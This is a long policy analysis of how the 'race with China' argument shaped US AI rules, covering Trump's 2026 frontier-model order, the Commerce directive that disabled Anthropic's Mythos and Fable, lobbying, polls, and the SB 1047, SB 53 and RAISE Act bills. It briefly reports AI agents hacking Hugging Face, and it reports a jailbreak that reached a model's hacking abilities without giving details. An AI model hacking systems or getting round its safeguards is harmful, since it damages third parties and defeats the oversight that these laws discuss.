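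The centre kept much of its old mandate. It remained part of NIST, was still industry's main contact, and continued to offer voluntary agreements and unclassified tests. Its new duties mostly concerned foreign AI systems and foreign regulation, and its mandate no longer included individual rights.

Autonomy also dropped out of the centre's stated focus, which was now "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In 2025 it was far easier for a tester to demonstrate that a model helped with a cyberattack than that its developer might one day lose control of it. This is the best evidence in these documents that controls on loss of control are dropped first. But "such as" left the list open, and a month later the Action Plan gave the centre a role in research on controlling AI systems.

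Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

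The centre's later work supports the second reading better than its list of risks does. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers can supply versions with reduced safeguards. Such versions are useful because a model that normally refuses to help make a weapon may still be able to.

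The number of participating companies rose from two to five under President Trump, who often talked about dominance. The centre also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect his administration's priorities, which may have narrowed what it tests for. The agreements are useful only if the centre has the staff and money to act on them, and its budget is small.

### Separating the language from the president

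The clearest break between Biden and Trump was in rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Four of the eight principles in the 2023 order concerned workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The Action Plan has a section on retraining workers, but it also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guidance on AI risk. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the guidance doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Because NIST's guidance is voluntary, these edits would do little to help American companies compete with Chinese ones, and the change of party explains them much better than competition with China does.

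Trump's decision to end the reporting duty is harder to explain, because any of three motives would have led him to revoke it when he did. He may have thought it would slow American companies, opposed it because it was Biden's, or disliked regulation in general.

Two comparisons hold the president constant. Under Biden, the document that discussed competitors more also had more detailed testing plans. Under Trump, the January 2025 order had no safety provisions and mentioned no rival, while the July 2025 plan described a race with China and included several measures against catastrophic risk. If race language by itself removed such measures, the July plan should have had fewer of them than the January order, but it had more.

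The second comparison is weaker than the first. Trump signed Order 14179 three days after taking office, mainly to clear away old policies and commission new ones. The order may have left out testing only because his officials hadn't yet decided what to do.

Neither president added a compulsory safety duty for frontier developers in his later text, so race language might discourage compulsory controls without affecting voluntary ones. But Biden also had a legal reason for caution. The Defense Production Act let him demand information, though it is much less clear that it would have let him make a company delay a model until it passed a test. However he talked about China, a president who wanted that power would probably have needed a new law from Congress.

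## Whether the China argument changes decisions: lobbying, opinion and the 2026 frontier-model order

A sceptic about framing would say that the race with China explains very little about AI policy, because officials bring it up after they have made their decisions. On this view, policy depends on which companies influence the government, which party is in office and how dangerous the latest models seem, so the rules would stay much the same if everyone in Washington stopped talking about a race.

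The best reason to doubt that the China argument changes decisions is that people who agree about the race often want opposite policies, as Amodei and Huang do on chip exports. Opponents of American regulation even make incompatible claims about China, some saying it regulates too little and others that it regulates too much. Usually they argue that China won't restrain its companies, so America shouldn't restrain its own. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

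Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged access to information exaggerated a foreign threat and stood to gain from competitive policies. The comparison gives only limited support to sceptics who doubt that the China argument changes decisions, because a company that wants fewer rules still needs an argument that officials will accept. If the threat of China persuades officials and a complaint about compliance costs wouldn't, the argument affects the decision even though the company's motive is selfish. Sceptics therefore have to show that the companies would have won without it.

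It is usually impossible to check whether the China argument changes a decision, but Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, comes close to a test. Someone leaked the draft, Trump said he didn't sign it because of the US lead over China, and twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text.

### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the alarm that followed. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system for AI models, similar to the one for new medicines.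 The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected.

Trump's advisers fell into three camps, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks wanted to leave companies alone as far as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, because foreign adversaries could turn them into weapons. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

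Hegseth and Sacks both cited foreign rivals, Hegseth to argue for restrictions and Sacks to argue against them. All of these people worked for the same Republican president, so party affiliation can't explain why one camp did better than another. Republicans outside the government disagreed too. Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

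Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft, which was close to what Wiles and Bessent wanted. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Journalists often described this as 90 days before public release, but the public might have had to wait longer, since the partners would get access first. The drafters also wrote that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

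Compulsory testing had therefore dropped out before Trump saw the text he refused to sign.

### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a ceremony on 21 May. Officials cancelled it about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

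Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, had just called him. One official told reporters that Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". According to Gizmodo, he argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Only the second argument depends on China.

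A voluntary review won't make the United States lose its lead if companies worried about the delay can refuse to take part. The China argument therefore has force only if companies would feel unable to refuse, or if a later government would make the scheme compulsory. Sacks may have been right to worry about both, but the draft already had the clause about licensing, and it is hard to see what else the drafters could have written to reassure him.

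The reports contain several other explanations for the cancellation:

- A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is an insulting name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for this, according to PYMNTS.
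- Several chief executives could not come to the ceremony, as people familiar with the plans told Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).
- Officials were quarrelling over who should do what. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding software flaws, when other agencies had the expertise.

Most of these explanations could be true together. Trump may dislike regulation, hear from friends who also dislike it, and find the lead over China the easiest reason to give in public. The anonymous sources had their own interests too, since an official who lost the argument would rather blame a secret phone call than admit that the case was weak.

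The split among companies complicates any simple explanation based on industry interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had caused the alarm, had told the government they favoured the voluntary system. Even if the industry's wishes decided the matter, someone still had to choose which companies represented the industry.

### What changed in twelve days

Trump approved a revised order on Monday 1 June, after a White House meeting, and signed it the next day. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving it. Senior aides had told Trump that the government couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had said the same, because their models kept getting more powerful.

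The order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) matches the May draft almost word for word, except that the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. The other changes are small, such as adding the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Both versions include Trump's praise for "global AI dominance" and his refusal to "stifle this innovation", and neither names China.

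Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to do two things.

First, they had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count, so a model with mediocre ones would not be covered even if it could help someone make a pathogen or tended to escape its developer's control. The threshold is also secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and outsiders can't check the answer.

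Second, officials had to design the voluntary framework for access to covered models, under which a developer and the government can jointly choose the trusted partners. The section sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. It has no provision for alarming test findings and gives officials no power to delay a release.

Section 3 ends with the licensing clause, which is unchanged from the draft. The clause doesn't stop officials from requiring a licence under another law.

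Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the licensing clause. It also reported that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others pressed to make it mandatory. The clause and the voluntary framework were already in the May draft, so the shorter window was the only visible gain from the cancelled signing. If Sacks won the other two points, he either won them before the signing fell through or defended them afterwards.

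| | May draft | June order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Models covered | Those above a secret threshold of cyber ability | Those above a secret threshold of cyber ability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

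### How much of this was about China

The China argument may well have reduced the government's access by 60 days. Trump cited America's lead over China as his reason for stopping the order, Sacks had just made that case to him, and the new text shortened the delay that Sacks had complained about. CSIS thinks the change probably reflects a compromise between officials worried about security and others who feared that regulation would harm innovation and America's edge over China.

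Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 gives testers less time to learn how a model behaves, try to get around its safeguards, and warn the owners of any software it can break into. But it also reduces the number of models under review at once. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models to examine at any one time under a 90-day review, and two under a 30-day review. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the government's testing centre has the resources to examine six at once.

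Companies would have objected to a 90-day wait even if China had no AI industry. The draft let each company decide whether to wait, so one that did could lose customers to an American competitor that didn't. According to WIRED, Sacks and some AI companies told the White House that 90 days was too burdensome for such a fast-changing industry. Trump signed once he felt that enough companies accepted 30 days.

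The China argument explains even less well why Trump signed. America's lead can't have changed much in twelve days, and a 30-day review also gets in the way of that lead, though for less time. The difference was that aides kept pressing him and companies came to accept the order. One of those aides, Bessent, said the same month that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, so he evidently saw no contradiction between winning the race and testing the models. WIRED also reported that Bessent's planned talks with China about AI had been on hold until the government settled its own policy, so the delay meant to protect America's lead held up those talks too.

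On this evidence, the sceptic is mostly right about why the order exists, but less clearly right about its terms. Fear of Mythos put testing on the agenda and kept it there. The race argument probably helped shorten the review, though commercial pressure might have shortened it anyway.

The China argument could also have had a larger effect earlier. In April and early May some officials were considering licences and compulsory testing, but those ideas were gone by the time the draft leaked. If officials dropped them because they expected Sacks and others to object that China would benefit, comparing the draft with the signed order would miss the argument's most important effect. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe voluntary measures as the ceiling of this administration's policy on frontier AI. It is unclear from reports on the May negotiations whether the China argument, industry pressure or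 Trump's own dislike of rules set that ceiling.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House told reporters in August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Trump's order made the threshold and the tests secret but didn't classify the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

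Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* cites them as saying that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), be state of the art and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release, which gives testers a realistic version to examine but leaves little time to fix anything fundamental.

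Open models are excluded. The framework reportedly adds that nothing in it restricts open models once a developer has released them.

Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks. A developer can't recall an open model, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, provided that they are capable enough to be dangerous. The exclusion makes much more sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, which Bessent and Huang both want. It is one of the few provisions in American policy whose design seems to depend on competition with a rival.

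The exclusion may have more mundane explanations, though. Officials may have thought that no American open model was good enough at hacking to need a review, or companies that publish open models may have asked for an exemption. The first explanation would make the exclusion unnecessary, since the threshold would already leave those models out, and any model above it would be dangerous whether or not its weights were secret. The second is plausible, and a company asking for an exemption would very likely have mentioned China. Until the White House publishes its reasons, the exclusion is only suggestive evidence that the China argument changed the order.

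The officials behind the June order were worried about people using a model to hack, and the order covered only that risk. By September, officials' concerns had changed. Trump and six companies agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in an incident involving OpenAI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised independent audits and internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models.

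The talk of racing continued, and after the September meeting Amodei said that the companies had to make sure "we can win" and "win safely". The commitment, like the June framework, had no means of enforcement, and Trump still opposed federal legislation. The government therefore seems to have chosen which risks to address in response to immediate danger, but avoided binding rules because it had consistently disliked them.

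### The directive that shut down two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully. In a letter signed by Lutnick, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the directive, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

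The government didn't publish the letter, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a power to control new technologies essential to national security, and the second was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The firm calls the step unprecedented because Commerce had long held that using software over the internet is not an export.

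The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could use one to reach the models' hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that the technique was narrow and that it believed people could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such restrictions. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that by 1 July Commerce had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access without having learned exactly why access had been lost.

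For a little over two weeks, Anthropic faced a compulsory licence on a frontier model, justified partly by China. This suggests that rivalry with China can add controls as well as remove them. Hegseth's camp had lost the argument over the executive order, but its reasoning was enough to support the strictest action the government took against any model that year. As with Biden's reporting duty, the legal power came from treating AI as a matter of national security.

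The rule was still an odd safety measure because it depended on a user's nationality. An American criminal with the same jailbreak needed no licence. The rule also applied to every foreign country, including allies. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models. A government that wanted above all to win would probably not have switched off two of the country's strongest products. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the directive would push Chinese-born researchers to go home.

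Ball couldn't tell whether hawkishness or a campaign against Anthropic motivated the directive. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. If the directive was a punishment, the references to China and Russia were only the legal form it took, as someone who doubts that framing changes decisions would expect.

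### What companies have used the argument for

In 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim studied how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. Transformer published a long article based on the study. The evidence consists of newspaper advertisements, industry papers, essays, congressional testimony and submissions to the government. It runs from 2017, when China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, to 2026.

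Over those nine years companies asked for very different things:

- **Freedom from rules.** In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, made a similar case in 2025 against a patchwork of state AI laws, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that made it against a California safety bill.
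- **Military contracts.** Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the armed forces, pressed the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- **Public money and infrastructure.** Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up.
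- **Rules on chips.** Companies used the argument both for and against export controls.

One official who looked into Altman's argument concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Officials can recognise a self-interested argument, so how often companies make the China argument is a poor measure of its influence.

OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, from building data centres to loosening copyright. Abiri found the same theme in other submissions. Anthropic referred to China's "powerful dual-use AI systems", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". These documents show how common the argument had become. But if a company cites China in support of all its requests and the government grants only some, the China argument can't explain why those requests succeeded and the others failed.

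To measure the argument's influence, researchers would need to compare how often similar requests succeeded with and without it. The study instead traces a history, mostly selecting cases where someone used the argument. This is a reasonable way to learn who uses it and for what, but it gives weak evidence about whether it works. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved, and Congress has failed to regulate technology companies for many reasons.

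Hiring also makes it hard to tell whether lobbying changes policy. Several people who worked on Biden's chip controls had come from the same research centre, CSET, and several of Trump's advisers came from investment firms or AI companies. If a president appoints people who already hold a view, policy will closely match what lobbyists for that view want, even if the lobbyists persuaded no one.

The researchers aren't neutral either. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued against race language for years, and Hashim edits Transformer. The publication's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at CSET and the research organisation RAND, and the article describes both as influences on Biden's policy. Transformer discloses this, and the article criticises people its funder supported, which counts in its favour.

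*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that industry witnesses in the Senate hearings linked lightly regulated AI with American values and competition between nations, and that a number of senators then made the same link. Politicians were worrying about China long before those hearings, so senators may have repeated the point because it supported a view they already held, though one or more might have got the idea from the witnesses.

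### What voters choose

Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz have both argued that strict rules would let China get ahead. Most American voters seem willing to take that risk. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that when the polling firm Change Research made 2,702 registered voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules, even if this meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats and independents.

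The result fits the firm's other surveys. In February 2026, 70 percent of 1,741 registered voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected the change to be bad (43 percent) than good (25 percent). In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, so voters do care about the race, but they care more about safety when they can't have both.

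Swartz gives no percentages for the choice between rules and the lead, so "a majority" could mean 51 percent or 75. The wording also matters, because "potentially" ceding a lead sounds milder than losing a race to the Chinese Communist Party. "Stricter rules" could mean anything from child-safety requirements to a power to stop a training run, so someone worried about chatbots and children would give the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons.

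A poll of this kind can't show whether mentioning China changes anyone's mind, because everyone gets the same question. Testing that requires giving people different messages at random, as Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Some people read a nationalist message about the need to stay ahead of China in AI. Others read about the danger that an arms race could lead to war, or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read none of these.

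Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both. The messages made little difference, although people who had read about the risk of war agreed more with cooperation than with military investment.

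This is some evidence against a strong framing effect, at least on the public. But the survey is old, and most respondents had never used a capable chatbot. Its questions covered weapons and cooperation, but not testing or incident reporting. People who read a short message once may also react differently from people who have heard the same message for years.

A company doesn't need to convince the public if it can convince a president. Most voters wanted stricter rules in the spring of 2026, but in May three men spoke to Trump over one night and he did not sign the frontier-model order as planned. An experiment on officials would come closer to the real decision than one on the public. Researchers could give congressional staff summaries of the same testing bill, add a sentence about China to half of them, and ask how long a review the staff would support.

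## State laws, federal preemption and bills in Congress

Several years of draft legislation allow a comparison of AI rules over time, though not an experimental test of the effect of competitive framing. California's first bill on frontier models would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 mostly require developers to publish their safety plans. In 2026 members of Congress offered to restore some of what the states had dropped if the states stopped writing such laws. At every stage companies and politicians talked about American leadership, and some also talked about China.

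### What SB 1047 would have done

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and California's legislature passed it that August. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for operations.

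Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities, and be able to shut the model down completely, even during training. Before using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or put it to work inside the company. The ban on internal use is a rule about production, which California could enforce directly.

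Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer who could train a covered model and be able to shut off that customer's access.

The largest fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have owed $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for the next. But the attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

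Legislators had softened the bill before they passed it. The successive digests in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) show that an earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The final version instead required developers to send a signed statement to the attorney general. One change made the bill stricter by starting annual audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

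### How opponents used China

Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill, predicting that it would hamper innovation and undermine Californian and American competitiveness, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would "weaken the United States' position as the global leader in technology". Some Democrats agreed. Representative Zoe Lofgren feared a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI", in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. The letters are mostly about American leadership in general, while the website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for was more direct about China.

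OpenAI argued instead that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of the bill's implications for competitiveness and national security. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that only a "clear federal framework" would help the country keep its advantage over rivals such as China (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision. A company can make Kwon's argument against any state AI law, however sensible, and as of 2024 Congress had not passed a frontier-model law that could take a state law's place.

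Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention China. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But his main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He rejected the idea, close to OpenAI's position, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

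The veto message may not include all the governor's reasons, so the race argument could have influenced him. His stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, fits poorly with the bill he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties are much lighter than SB 1047's, so the weight of the duties probably mattered more to him than he let on.

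### What the later laws kept

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as signed) |
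|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; some who fine-tune them; owners of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| **Main duties** | Test and safeguard models; don't use or release one that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send risk summaries to the state | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce risks; file ownership details with the state |
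| **Full shutdown** | Developers must be able to do it | No duty | No duty |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | Optional | Optional |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Maximum fines** | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

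SB 53 dropped the earlier ban on releasing a dangerous model, the shutdown duty, compulsory audits and the rules for companies that rent out computing power. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to meet all of SB 53's requirements, but California can impose it for a missing document even if nobody has been hurt.

Provisions on loss of control survived better than other safeguards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares six state bills, credits SB 53 with adding loss of control to the risks developers must consider, and New York and Illinois did the same. SB 1047 had partly covered this risk by counting a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if it raised the risk of critical harm. Even so, the three states' inclusion of loss of control is evidence against the view of some critics that race thinking leads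 lawmakers to drop such safeguards first.

New York's legislators originally wanted to require more than California did. An early version of the RAISE Act protected whistleblowers and required outside evaluations, which developers fiercely opposed. It also covered "distilled" models if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added the provision on distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. If so, Chinese competition briefly made an American safety bill broader. The final text included none of the three provisions.

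New York therefore ended up with roughly California's law, though it requires faster incident reports and sets larger fines. This resembles the California effect, except that New York mostly lowered its requirements to match California's.

European negotiators had no American lead to protect, yet experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. EU legislators never seriously considered a compulsory shutdown power or duties for computing providers. This suggests that the harshest parts of SB 1047 could have failed without anyone mentioning China, although Europe's own worries about competitiveness weaken the comparison.

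The remaining requirements were close to what the leading developers already did, and they depend a good deal on those developers' goodwill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. The threshold of 10^26 operations is another weakness, because a developer that trains efficiently could build a very capable model below it and stay outside all three states' laws. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified, based on estimates, only three models above that threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between it and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

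### Preemption with nothing in exchange

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them. Their 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to build or use. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced nearly all state laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz could cite competition with China in its defense.

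Supporters of the moratorium first cut it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Even so, a Republican Senate had declined to give AI companies the moratorium they were asking for in the name of beating China.

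Trump's allies tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, a natural place for a measure they presented as vital to national strength. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, called the idea "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". It also describes a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws, with safety-minded donors funding one side. The race argument therefore faced organised, well-funded opposition, which may be one reason it failed.

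On 11 December 2025 Trump issued the executive order that opened with the need "to win". It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. Trump also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, and how state governments buy and use AI. He made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The choice of exceptions looks political, since parents are a large group of voters and few voters in 2025 were writing to Congress about losing control of AI.

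An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a judge or Congress. States kept legislating in the meantime. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that same month, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework (described in Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*) and again asked Congress for preemption.

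### Preemption as a trade

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. Bullock reports that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos prompted her decision. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

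Both of the draft's sponsors used competitive language. Obernolte said it "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would put the country in a position "to set the global standard", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Yet the draft's audit requirements went further than those of any state law. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. The auditor would check whether they were obeying the law and whether their efforts to reduce catastrophic risk were adequate. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and could be fined up to $1 million per day of violation. The government's testing centre would get $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

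Licensing matters because developers choose and pay their own auditors. Without standards, Bullock expects a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Illinois has no express power to write detailed rules for auditors, while the federal agency would have to write rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. But the draft is unclear about what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. A developer might be able to hire the auditor, hand over the documents, ignore the findings and release the model anyway, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden the release.

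In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. This would block the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. How many other laws it would block depends on how courts read "specifically". Bullock expects judges to look at what a law does as well as what it is called, and cites a Supreme Court case about pig slaughter. Federal law stopped California from regulating slaughterhouses, so the state banned the sale of meat from animals that slaughterhouses had mistreated. The court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law about the use of chatbots could be blocked if developers could obey it only by training their models differently.

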